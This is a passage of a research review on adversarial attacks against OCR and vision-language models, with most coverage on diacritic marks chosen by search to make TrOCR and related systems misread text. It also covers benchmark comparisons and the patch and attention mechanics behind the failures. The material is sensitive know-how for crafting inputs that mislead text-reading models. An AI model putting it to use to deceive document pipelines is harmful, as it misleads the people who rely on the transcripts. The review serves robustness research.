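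The fourth system is the sliced-image translation model from Salesky and colleagues. Arabic vowel marks on nearly every word had lowered its BLEU score by about a fifth, but five marks chosen by search reduced the German version's chrF by 58%. The comparison is rough because the language, marks and measure all differ, but it is consistent with placement mattering more than quantity.

Some of the measured damage may also come from normal German spelling, where two dots over a vowel can turn one word into another: *schon* means "already" and *schön* means "beautiful". The search could add those dots (U+0308), so the model may sometimes have lost points for correctly translating a different German word. The study's human subjects read only English sentences, so there is no evidence that German readers would have recovered the original meaning.

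### Can people still read the text?

The researchers tested readability with a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 200 people with at least a US high-school education and removed six identical low-quality responses, leaving 194. Participants received $1.50 and took just under three minutes on average. The advertisement did not mention accents.

In the first task, people retyped sentences, leaving out the marks. Ignoring small differences in punctuation and capital letters, between 93.3% and 97.9% got each sentence right, so between 4 and 13 people got it wrong. Most of the errors replaced a marked word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub". Others had more to do with grammar than with accents. For example, some people changed "lay" to "laid" in "John lay the ball in the box", and "laid" is what most English speakers would have written.

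The survey contained five sentences to retype, but the paper gives this range for "the three example sentences". Either "three" is a mistake or two results are missing.

The second task was to pick out the toxic comments from a list of twelve, half of them toxic. At least 98.5% of people gave the expected answer for each of the six harmless comments, including 99.0% for "Pic of the day Wednesday". Agreement was lower on some of the toxic ones. Only 80.4% counted "this band sucks anyways" as toxic, perhaps because the others found it mild rather than unreadable.

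The survey had no second group judging the same comments without marks, so its results can't separate those explanations. The Mechanical Turk figures combine trouble with the marks, typing slips and disagreement about what counts as rude. Eger and colleagues did have a baseline of unaltered text, which mattered because people often made copying mistakes even on those sentences.

A more serious problem is that the researchers picked short sentences by hand. For the second task, they deliberately chose six that the TrOCR-based classifier had labelled correctly and six that it had not, so its accuracy on this set was fixed at 50%. The survey can show that people understood particular sentences that the classifier got wrong, but not how large the gap between people and the classifier is.

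Selecting results by hand also leaves out the least readable text the search might produce. The search's objective has no term for legibility, so if a stroke through the middle of a letter lowers the score most, the search will choose it, even if it also makes the letter hard for people to read. Eger and colleagues had already shown that accented English is generally easy to read, but it remains unclear how often the marks that most harm a model also cause people difficulty. Showing readers a random sample of the search's results, together with the unmarked sentences, would answer that.

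### Would random marks do as well?

The study compares marks chosen by a search with no marks. It doesn't report the effect of adding five marks at random, so the damage could come from the search or just from TrOCR's poor handling of unusual accents.

Evidence from the earlier attacks makes this plausible. Boucher writes that random changes also tended to work well in those attacks. When the researchers made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt usually succeeded, particularly against classifiers. The thesis also compares two versions of an attack on a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The search could force a chosen label up to 80.0% of the time with access to the model's probabilities, and up to 79.6% of the time with access only to the label. With only the label, every failed candidate gets the same score, so the search has no guidance until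 one happens to succeed. The similar success rates suggest that most of the successes came from random sampling.

Those attacks were on models of encoded text, which often fail on any unfamiliar code point. An accent is a small change in the pixels of an image model's input, and many random accents may do little harm. The earlier result therefore may not hold for TrOCR.

Two controls would show how much of the damage is due to the evolutionary search. The average damage from one random set of five marks would show how fragile the system is to accents in general. The damage from the worst of 352 random sets would show what an attacker could do with the same number of queries and no evolution. Only the difference between the damage from that worst set and the published result would be due to the search.

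If random accents cause most of the errors, a model trained on English is likely to make similar errors on ordinary documents full of foreign names, even when nobody is attacking it. If most of the errors occur only when a search chooses the accents, the same model may work well in everyday use and fail only on text that someone has altered to mislead it.

### Which systems the results cover

*When Vision Fails* tests only one OCR system, TrOCR, although its title refers to ViTs and OCR in general. Three of the five results depend on TrOCR, so they are not independent confirmations, though they do show how its misreadings affect later steps. TrOCR's encoder is also the only true ViT in the study, because the German translation model has a convolutional block and overlapping slices. The study does not target Tesseract, the engine in the original OCR defence.

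CANINE is a text model and does not read images. Google researchers designed it to work without a tokenizer by converting each code point directly into a vector. An added accent gives it an extra code point, and a character that looks identical to the original would also change its input. Its drop from 67.6 to 5.0 is the largest in the table, but it should be counted among the failures of text models. It shows that removing the tokenizer is not enough to make a model robust to added marks.

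Boucher, Blessing and colleagues describe their targets as production models published by Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Google, but they ran every attack on local copies and did not test any online service. The question-answering version of CANINE came from an individual user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A live service might clean its input, use a different font or charge for each of the 352 queries. Cost limited the experiments in *Bad Characters*, which attacked Google's and Microsoft's online translators. Boucher reports that the researchers used only 20 sentences and cut the search from ten rounds to three.

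Font and layout also matter. The paper notes that when a model reads rendered text, choices such as font, font size and image dimensions become part of the model's settings. Long text has to be split across several images, and if a split falls inside a word, the model loses neighbouring letters that would have helped it recognise the rest. The only font the paper cites is Arial Unicode MS. A mark that causes an error in that font could be thinner, higher or further from the letter in another. The paper doesn't test whether its marks still cause errors in other fonts, or whether marks found for one model work on another.

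The evidence is also older than its 2025 publication date suggests. Boucher created the code repository in November 2021, and the thesis lists the paper as still under review in December 2023. All the models date from 2022 or earlier, before general-purpose VLMs became a common way to transcribe documents. The figures of 12 edits and 24.2 chrF therefore come from an older generation of systems.

Later citations can make the finding sound broader. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites the study as showing that altered words can fool "OCR systems and ViT backbones", in the plural, and uses it to motivate a new benchmark for document layouts, but the citation adds no new measurement of diacritics. Repeating the original attack on a current VLM would take 352 transcriptions for each sentence at each budget, and another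 352 for the random control.

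## Which text-reading systems make the most errors on altered characters?

Researchers have tested altered text on many systems newer than those in *When Vision Fails*, including general-purpose vision-language models. Most of these tests use random or rule-based changes, so they measure typical rather than worst-case damage.

### Fifteen systems on the same pages

Lee and colleagues made the broadest comparison of current systems. Their benchmark, FaithC4 (July 2026), contains 1,455 single pages of web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. Each page has an unaltered version and several versions with about 5% of the characters changed. One altered version shuffles the inner letters of some words. Another swaps in similar-looking letters from the same alphabet, so that "standard" might become "stsndord". A third replaces every letter of a word at random. Chinese pages have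 no shuffled version because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. None of the changes adds a diacritic.

The general-purpose VLMs were told only to extract the text, with no warning that it might contain errors. For eight of the 15 systems, the table gives the WER on clean English pages and the percentage points that each change added, with the perturbed text as the reference.

| System | Type | Clean WER | Shuffled | Similar letters | Random letters |
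|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Pipeline OCR | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Pipeline OCR | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
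| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

General VLMs had the largest losses, up to 6.9 points, compared with 0.1 to 3.4 for OCR-specialised VLMs and at most 0.72 for pipeline OCR. But the groups overlap a good deal. The OCR-specialised olmOCR-2 lost more than the general-purpose GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini-3-Flash, another general VLM, lost at most 0.23 points, similar to pipeline OCR. Accuracy on clean pages was a poor predictor of these losses. Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest word error rate on clean pages of any general VLM, but its largest loss was ten times that of Gemini-3-Flash.

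Random letters did the least harm to nearly every system. This is partly because replacing a whole word uses up the 5% quickly, so these pages have fewer altered words (4.1%, compared with 7.3% on shuffled pages). Qwen3.5-4B also misread a smaller share of the altered words, 1.35% compared with 3.00% on shuffled pages. Unlike a random string, a shuffled word still resembles a real word that the model could restore.

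Lee and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the three types of system rank in the same order in all three languages. On Chinese pages, Qwen3-VL-4B did very slightly better with altered characters than without, while Tesseract lost up to 0.70 points and the OCR-specialised LightOnOCR-2 up to 3.46. On Korean pages with random characters, Tesseract had the largest loss, 3.59 points, and its WER was already 40% on clean pages. docTR supports neither language. The benchmark therefore shows an advantage for pipeline OCR only in English.

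The scores also leave out pages where a model failed completely, for example by repeating itself endlessly, though a user would still have to deal with those pages. Only 255 of the 500 Chinese pages counted toward the score for the small Gemma4-E2B.

### Most of the new errors are in unaltered words

Most of the extra errors are in unaltered words. On an average English page of 599 words, shuffling changes about 44. Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 2 words wrong on a clean page and 18 on a shuffled one, and 16 of those 18 are unaltered words. Its error rate on unaltered words rises from 0.40% to 2.93%, or 7.3 times the clean rate.

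Lee and colleagues report that general vision-language models made up to 7.3 times as many errors on altered text as on clean text. The error rate of olmOCR-2, a specialised OCR model, rose about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. Tesseract and docTR made between 1.2 and 2.7 times as many errors as on clean text.

InternVL gets about 10% of the altered words wrong, which accounts for less than one point of its 6.9-point WER loss. The rest comes from errors on unaltered text. Because the total loss is close to the share of altered words on a shuffled page, the WER figure alone could be misread as evidence that InternVL repairs nearly all of them.

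The study doesn't classify these other errors. A model that skips or repeats a line would lose altered and unaltered words together, which would explain why the two error rates are so close (3.95% and 2.93% for Qwen3-VL-4B). An altered word could also cause errors in the words after it, since a VLM generates each piece of text using the earlier pieces as context. Measuring how far the errors are from the nearest altered word would help distinguish these explanations.

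### How often does a model rewrite a word?

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on shuffled words into four groups: rewritten as the original word, close to the altered word, moderately close, and unrelated. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the original word in 27% of its errors, and olmOCR-2 did so in 59%. These percentages are shares of the errors, although the paper describes them as shares of the altered words. The four groups add up to 100%, which leaves no room for words the model copied correctly, and Qwen3.5-4B misread only 3% of the altered words.

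To get the share of altered words that a model rewrote, multiply the two rates:

- Qwen3.5-4B: 3.00% × 27.35% ≈ 0.8%
- olmOCR-2: 4.81% × 58.63% ≈ 2.8%

InternVL silently corrects about 4.8% of shuffled words, the highest rate, while most other VLMs correct between 0.2% and 2%. olmOCR-2 corrects about one in 35, or slightly more than one per page. Even a rate this low is a problem for a legal transcript, because a proofreader has no reason to check a correctly spelled word against the image. The rate also depends on the task. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word at a time, it rewrote 4.9% of the shuffled words, compared with about 1.2% on full pages.

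They argue that a stronger language prior leads to more rewriting, but Gemini-3-Flash's results are hard to reconcile with this. As a commercial general-purpose model, it presumably has a stronger prior than open models with 4 billion parameters, yet it rewrote none of roughly 20,000 shuffled words. Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrote fewer than one in a thousand. olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2, whose training on documents should have weakened their priors, had the highest shares of rewriting among their errors.

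Lee and colleagues couldn't test their argument directly, because they didn't measure the priors. Their results by model size don't confirm or refute it either. In the Qwen3.5 family, the average loss was 1.6 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.8 at 2 billion, and between 1.2 and 1.3 at 4, 9 and 27 billion. Even those differences may be noise, because Qwen3.5-4B lost 1.48 points on shuffled pages in this test but 2.29 in the main results.

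More plausibly, a model rewrites text when its prior outweighs what its encoder gets from the image. Gemini-3-Flash could then have a strong prior and still copy faithfully, because its encoder is good enough that the prior rarely decides the output. Outside researchers can't inspect the model to check this. The model's English scores also cover only 456 of the 500 pages, although the study lists no failed English pages for it.

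Lee and colleagues also ran one test on real documents, asking for the product codes in 150 product-compliance files. The codes are ten-character strings such as B0CNSR37BD that no language prior could predict. When docTR transcribed the files and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the codes out of the transcripts, F1 was 96.1. Qwen3.5-4B, working directly from the images, reached 93.8, but the other four VLMs tested this way scored between 35 and 78. The comparison favours the OCR systems because a much larger language model helped them find the codes, while each small VLM had to find and copy them on its own.

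### Pages of random letters

FaithC4 leaves about 95% of each page intact. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues removed all real words. They tested DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that compresses a whole page into as few as 64 vision tokens, the units of image information passed to its language model. They suspected that the model's high scores came partly from guessing.

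The researchers started with 112 English pages and made versions of the same length from "words" of two to ten random letters in mixed upper and lower case. The table shows precision, which they used to measure accuracy. Of the three DeepSeek-OCR modes tested, Tiny compresses the page the most and Base the least.

| System | Normal text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 (pipeline) | 94.4% | 89.5% |
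| MonkeyOCR, 3 billion parameters | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% |

PaddleOCR-v5 scored lower than most of the VLMs on normal text but beat every other system by almost ten points on random letters. DeepSeek-OCR's score dropped more with stronger compression, as one would expect if the language model fills in whatever the image tokens leave out.

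The contrast between architectures is uncertain because only one of the two pipeline systems, PaddleOCR-v5, worked. The other, MinerU, scored below 10% even on normal text because its detector treated the whole page as a single box. Liang and colleagues conclude that all the end-to-end models depend heavily on language, but MonkeyOCR lost 17 points, far fewer than the 68 that DeepSeek-OCR lost in Tiny mode.

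Smaller changes did less damage. Swapping two letters in a tenth of the words lowered DeepSeek-OCR's score by 9.9 points in Tiny mode and 4.2 in Base. Liang and colleagues also shuffled whole words, but for each page length they report the same figures with 5% of words shuffled as with 10%, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong.

Another test kept the spelling normal but made the sentences absurd, for example by replacing "published" with "breadboxed". This lowered the score by 11.2 points in Tiny mode but only 0.6 in Base mode, where random letters lowered it by 36. With enough image tokens, then, the model can read sentences that make little sense, but it still relies on familiar sequences of letters.

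*Reading or Guessing?* reports a similar pattern in ancient Greek and Arabic. Rearranging intact words raised the median CER by at most 1.65 points for any system. Rearranging letters raised it by 10.6 to 42.5 points for the five VLMs, but by only 2.5 to 6.1 points for Tesseract and Kraken, a pipeline recogniser trained on similar books. These results suggest that the advantage of pipeline OCR extends beyond English, at least where a recogniser for the script exists. On real Arabic scans, however, Tesseract had the highest error rate of all seven systems, so a system that resists altered letters can still produce a poor transcript.

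### When guessing should help

The tests described so far count it as an error when a system restores the original word, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, scored answers against the original word. This should favour a model that is good at guessing likely words. They cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined the pieces into new shapes. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed one half in red on top of the other in green.

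Ten human readers recognised every item. The best model result was 5.2% on the idioms and 20% on the English words. One prompt included the information that the picture showed a four-character idiom, which greatly narrows the options, but no model got more than 5% right with it.

This is far harsher than adding an accent or swapping letters, because it destroys the outlines of the characters. The researchers tested no pipeline OCR, and their models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from September 2025 or earlier. The experiment shows a limit on how much a language prior can help. A prior can help a model choose between readings that the image makes plausible, but here the encoders apparently provided too little information for that.

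VLMs do have an advantage on damaged images. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 poor microfilm scans of documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The general VLM Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had a median CER of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for docTR and 11.9% for Tesseract. But Qwen's average CER was higher than docTR's, at 11.2% compared with 10.2%, because Qwen failed badly on a few pages.

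Qwen was also inconsistent about spelling. Although the prompt asked for the original spelling, the model corrected the typing error "avejas" but kept "permamentes". A historian who knows that the model sometimes corrects words still can't recover the original from such a transcript.

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested models on OCR-Robust, a benchmark of images altered with blur, warping, colour shifts and artificial snow. They scored answers to 812 questions about the images, so the results reflect both reading and reasoning. Gemini-3-Flash was again the most robust model, keeping at least 86% of its accuracy on unaltered images under the worst condition. Systems that transcribed the image before passing the text to a language model showed no advantage. However, the transcriber was PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which is itself a vision-language model, so this result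 is not evidence against pipeline OCR.

### Diacritics that carry meaning

None of these experiments adds diacritics to text. The closest evidence on current systems comes from languages written with diacritics, where the page is unaltered and a correct transcript includes every mark.

*Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (Wright, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested OCR on 44 pages containing Lakota, an Indigenous language of North America. GLM-OCR, a small specialised vision-language model, misread 2.75% of the base characters, while Tesseract misread 28%. Both systems misread 85% of the diacritics. Most of the errors were missing diacritics.

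Thirty of these difficult pages are typescripts from the 1930s with diacritics added by hand. Training on about 35 transcribed pages cut the VLM's character error rate (CER) from 17.1% to 3.9%, so its image encoder could detect the marks. The earlier errors were due more to a lack of training on these marks than to a lack of image sharpness.

Dropping diacritics ruins a Lakota transcript, but it would undo an attack that adds them to English text. If GLM-OCR dropped the dot from "prȯblem", as it drops marks from Lakota, it would return "problem". It may not do this for marks chosen by a search, since TrOCR made other kinds of errors as well.

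In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), diacritic errors made up 27% of all errors for two vision-language models (VLMs) and only 2.7% for Tesseract, a pipeline OCR system. Because these are shares of each system's errors, they don't show whether the VLMs misread more marks than Tesseract did. Nearly half of Tesseract's errors were omitted text, which lowered the share of every other kind.

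A separate measure for diacritics avoids this problem. Oyerinde, Oyedele and Oyedele, in *Yorùbá OCR*, proposed one for Yorùbá, a West African language in which accents show tone. The letters *igba* can spell five unrelated words: *igba* is "two hundred", *igbá* "calabash" and *ìgbà* "season". Their diacritic error rate (DER) takes three steps:

1. Convert the reference and the output to Form D, which separates each accent from its letter.
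2. Keep only the combining marks, in order.
3. Divide the edit distance between the two sequences of marks by the number of marks in the reference.

If the page shows *ìgbà* and the output is *igbà*, "a type of rope", one of four letters is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 25%. One of the two marks is missing, so the diacritic error rate (DER) is 50%. The researchers judged 50 lines for meaning, and their ratings correlated more strongly with DER (−0.78) than with CER (−0.61).

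DER does not count a mark on the wrong letter as an error. If the page shows *igbà* and the system outputs *ìgba*, DER is zero because both contain a single grave accent. A system that outputs no marks scores 100%, which is a useful baseline.

| System | CER | DER |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, after training on Yorùbá | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| Tesseract, Yorùbá setting | 124.4% | 87.1% |
| Tesseract, English setting | 120.4% | 95.9% |
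| PP-OCRv4 (pipeline), English | 174.5% | 110.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 253.5% | 152.2% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, without training | 543.3% | 227.3% |

Three of the six systems would have done better by leaving out every mark. Oyerinde and colleagues interpret the results as a failure on diacritics in particular, but the CERs make that doubtful. The test lines come from professionally typeset schoolbooks, and Tesseract normally reads printed Latin letters well, so a CER of 120% suggests a problem with the line images, the reference texts or the set-up. A system that can't read the letters will get the marks wrong too. The figures show that these systems failed on this test set, but not how much of the failure is due to tone marks.

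### Unfamiliar scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 vision-language models read unfamiliar shapes, using rendered text in 158 scripts. Its main measure is the share of sentences that a model transcribes with a character error rate of 5% or less. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 95.3% in Latin script, 82.7% on average across nine other widely used scripts, and 7.7% across the remaining 148.

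Averaged over scripts and models, 68.4% of the outputs for unfamiliar text were in the wrong script, and only 6% were empty. The models often substituted a similar script, transcribing Coptic as Greek and Syriac as Arabic. dots.ocr returned nothing far more often than average, in 42% of cases, which is a safer failure because a user can see it.

To test whether models knew the characters but expected the wrong alphabet, Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average and did not change for 125 of 149 scripts. For most scripts, the model apparently couldn't recognise the shapes even with a list of the candidates.

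By analogy, a model given an unfamiliar accented letter may output the nearest familiar one, which could be the plain letter or a different letter. GlotOCR Bench doesn't measure which is more common. It scores several versions of each output, including one without combining marks, and keeps the best score, so it can miss errors in the marks. It also doesn't test any pipeline OCR systems.

The table sets the main results side by side, though the losses are comparable only within a study.

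| Study | Architecture | Change | Reference text | Loss or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, English | Pipeline OCR | 5% of characters | Perturbed | 0.1 to 0.7 points of WER |
| | OCR-specialised VLMs | 5% of characters | Perturbed | 0.1 to 3.4 points of WER |
| | General VLMs | 5% of characters | Perturbed | Up to 6.9 points of WER |
| *Reading or Guessing?* | Pipeline OCR | Rearranged letters | Perturbed | 2.5 to 6.1 points of CER |
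| | VLMs | Rearranged letters | Perturbed | 10.6 to 42.5 points of CER |
| Liang and colleagues | PaddleOCR-v5 (pipeline) | Random letters throughout | Text as rendered | 4.9 points of precision |
| | DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | Random letters throughout | Text as rendered | 68.2 points of precision |
| Zhang and colleagues | VLMs | Spliced or overlaid characters | Original word | At least 80% of items wrong |
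| Wright and colleagues | GLM-OCR (VLM) and Tesseract (pipeline) | None; natural diacritics | Page as written | 85% of diacritics wrong |
| Oyerinde and colleagues | Trained PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (VLM) | None; natural diacritics | Page as printed | DER of 77.6% |
| Kargaran and colleagues | VLMs | None; 148 less common scripts | Text as rendered | At least 92% of sentences above 5% CER |

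## Why do vision transformers and language decoders misread altered characters?

Suppose a page shows "The prȯblem is old." and the transcript reads "The problem is old." The image encoder may have lost the dot over the "o", or it may have passed that information to the decoder, which wrote the ordinary spelling anyway because "problem" is much more likely in English. The transcript is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the model.

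Missing marks can't explain all of TrOCR's errors in *When Vision Fails*, because at least seven of the twelve edits came from something other than dropping or copying the marks. A language prior alone is unlikely to cause such errors, since the original words are usually more probable than the words that replaced them. The encoder probably passed misleading information to the decoder first.

### A six-pixel accent in TrOCR

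TrOCR resizes images to 384 by 384 pixels, according to Microsoft's settings file on Hugging Face. For a line of text 768 pixels wide and 48 high, this halves the width and multiplies the height by eight, so an accent 6 pixels wide and 4 high becomes a streak about 3 pixels wide and 32 high.

The 16-pixel patches do not overlap, as *Evaluation of Ensemble Learning Techniques for handwritten OCR Improvement* (2025) describes, so the streak fits into one column of the 24-by-24 grid unless it crosses a boundary, when it touches two. It fills exactly two rows if its top lies on a boundary and otherwise touches three. The accent therefore touches between 2 and 6 of the 576 patches, or 0.3 to 1%. The low end is more common, because 27 of the 32 possible horizontal positions keep the accent within one column. (Resizing also blurs edges, so a little grey can spill into neighbouring patches.)

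Each patch covers an area of the original line 32 pixels wide and 2 pixels high. If the line has about 40 characters, that is a thin slice through one or two letters. The body of an accented letter lies in patches below the accent, and the encoder has to connect them. Where a column of patches contains parts of two letters, only the position of the ink inside the patch shows which letter has the accent.

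The resizing also makes different accents look more alike. An acute and a grave of this size lean about 56 degrees from vertical in opposite directions, but after resizing, both are within about 5 degrees of vertical. Resizing a line twice as long would leave the accent only 1.5 pixels wide.

Squeezing long lines to fit a model's maximum width can reduce accuracy even on ordinary text. In *Rethinking Text Line Recognition Models* (2021), a recogniser with a transformer decoder became noticeably less accurate when lines were more than about twice that width, while one with a CTC decoder was insensitive to width. *LISTER* (2023) compared resizing with padding, which adds blank space and preserves the letters' proportions. On text of uncommon lengths, accuracy was 76.8% with padding and 65.9% with resizing to a width of 256 pixels. Padding may have suited LISTER because its feature extractor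 works mostly on local detail, so the same change might not help TrOCR.

### From patches to the whole line

A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies this list, x, by a learned matrix E and adds a vector p for the patch's position:

z = Ex + p

If a mark changes a patch's pixels by Δ, the patch's vector becomes z + EΔ. Patches the mark doesn't touch keep exactly the same vectors, because TrOCR is set to rescale pixel values by fixed constants rather than by each image's brightness. In a patch it does touch, the mark can cover 48 of the 256 pixels, almost a fifth.

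The exception is when the software crops the image tightly around the text, because a mark above the tallest letter then makes the image taller. If the height grew from 48 to 52 pixels, the vertical stretch would fall from a factor of 8 to about 7.4, changing the height and position of every letter on the line. A single accent could then alter nearly every patch that contains text.

Attention spreads even a local change. In each attention layer, patch i receives a weighted average of information from all patches j, with weights

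aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here q and k are vectors that the layer calculates from the patches, and d is the number of entries in each. If all the weights were equal, the 2 to 6 altered patches would supply at most about 1% of the average, but the weights are learned, so these patches may supply much more or almost nothing. An accent on the first word can affect the vectors for the last word after one layer.

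This arithmetic doesn't prove that TrOCR will misread the accent, because the dot on an i is about as small and a usable OCR system has to read it. A convolutional recogniser would lose the same detail if it received the same squeezed image. PIXEL, which is also a ViT, uses 16-pixel patches without squeezing the line into a square.

Training is a more likely explanation than size. *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* reports that Microsoft pretrained TrOCR on 684 million lines of English, where dotted i's are common and t's with rings below them are almost absent. The model therefore had little reason to learn to recognize such a ring or to ignore it. The Lakota results fit this explanation, since training on about 35 pages removed most of GLM-OCR's errors. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun et al., 2025) found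 that the ability to read text in images appears abruptly, after a lot of training. If ordinary letters take that much training, a model may never learn marks that are rare in its data.

### Are vision transformers easier to attack?

If patches and attention made a model fragile, ViTs should do worse than convolutional neural networks (CNNs) under direct attack. Researchers tested this in 2021 by attacking models that classify photographs. Their white-box attacks could change every pixel, but only slightly. With black as 0 and white as 1, the attack radius ε is the most that any pixel value may change. A standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

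x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L))

∇L gives the pixel changes that raise the model's error fastest, α is a small step size, and clip limits each pixel's total change to ε.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested publicly available models on 1,000 photographs. They also used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

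| Model | Type | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 1.0 |
| Swin-S/4 | Transformer with local attention | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Newer CNN | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Older CNN | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.4 |

The plain ViT was the most robust model at the smaller attack radius, 0.001. Its lead over the CNNs was smaller than the paper's text suggests, because the best CNN is listed at 30% under PGD in the text but ConvNeXt-S reaches 42.4% in the results. Swin, also a transformer, did worse than both CNNs under AutoAttack. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding when the image is saved would remove most of the perturbation. At a radius of 0.01, every model's accuracy under PGD was below 4%.

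*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used radii of 0.031 and 0.062 and concluded that ViTs were no more secure than CNNs. Two of its six attacks reduced every model to 0% accuracy. The two studies don't conflict, because any advantage ViTs have at a radius of 0.001 can disappear long before 0.031.

Training may explain the rest of the gap. Shao and colleagues chose models that their developers had tuned separately, because they thought a shared training recipe might favour some architectures. That same year, Bai and colleagues instead compared a ViT and a CNN of similar size that were trained in the same way. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they found the two indistinguishable under attack. The ViT still did better on photographs with natural changes, such as unusual styles or noise.

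Shao and colleagues proposed that ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns (fine detail such as thin lines and sharp edges). To test this, they split each PGD perturbation into coarse and fine parts and applied each part separately. When they raised the radius of the fine part from 0.001 to 0.01, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 33.4%, while ResNet50-32x4d's fell from 47.7% to 3.3%. When they applied only the coarse part, both models lost about 16 points.

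Newer work suggests that CNNs and ViTs differ more in how they are vulnerable than in how vulnerable they are. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both types of model, and accuracy fell to 0% for both. They then removed the finer detail from the attacked images. CNNs were almost as accurate on these images as on unattacked images with the same detail removed, while ViTs were still 10 to 20 points less accurate. Much of the damage to ViTs came from coarse and medium detail, and much of the damage to CNNs came from medium and fine detail.

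*In Transformer We Trust?*, a review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), concludes that ViTs are as vulnerable to attack as CNNs but often cope better with natural damage. It attributes the 59.8% accuracy of one ViT in the Shao study to special adversarial training, but that model had no such training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise cites the finding that transformers are not inherently more robust when training is the same. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) partly disagrees. It reports that three transformers used more robust features than most CNNs, but that the best CNNs can be comparable.

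All of these experiments used photographs, and a ViT's low sensitivity to fine detail may not survive OCR training. A model can recognise a dog without its whiskers, but OCR training penalises it for confusing a full stop with a comma. A ViT trained for OCR may therefore be sensitive to a thin accent, even though the accent is mostly fine detail. *When Vision Fails* doesn't settle the question, because it did not run its search on a convolutional OCR engine. Its image translation model has a convolutional block and still lost 58% of its score, so a convolutional block does not make a model immune.

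### How a decoder can override the image

In an idealised form, the probability that a decoder gives to a reading y is

p(y | image) ∝ p(image | y) × p(y)

The probability of a reading depends on how well it fits the image and on the language prior, which is how likely the word is before the image is considered. Suppose the image fits "prȯblem" 50 times better than "problem", but "problem" is 10,000 times more common in English. The odds then favour "problem" by 200 to 1, even though the dot is clear. A neural decoder doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but training on text can bias it towards common words in a similar way.

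TrOCR's decoder has such a prior from the start because its developers initialised it with the weights of RoBERTa, a text model, according to Hugging Face's *TrOCR (base-sized model, fine-tuned on SROIE)*. Its vocabulary of 50,265 pieces includes single bytes, so the decoder can in principle write any Unicode character. But a t with a ring below takes several pieces that rarely occur together in English, so the decoder would need strong evidence from the image to write them.

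### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues looked for this kind of override inside Qwen3-VL-4B, whose language model has 36 layers. They took one random word from each of 500 English pages and used four versions of it: unaltered, shuffled, with similar-looking letters, and with random letters. They highlighted the word in yellow and asked the model to reply with only that word.

They measured two things in every fourth layer and in the last. The first was the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the clean and altered pages, taken at the last token of the input, just before the model starts its answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The second was the share of attention that went to the image patches of the highlighted word.

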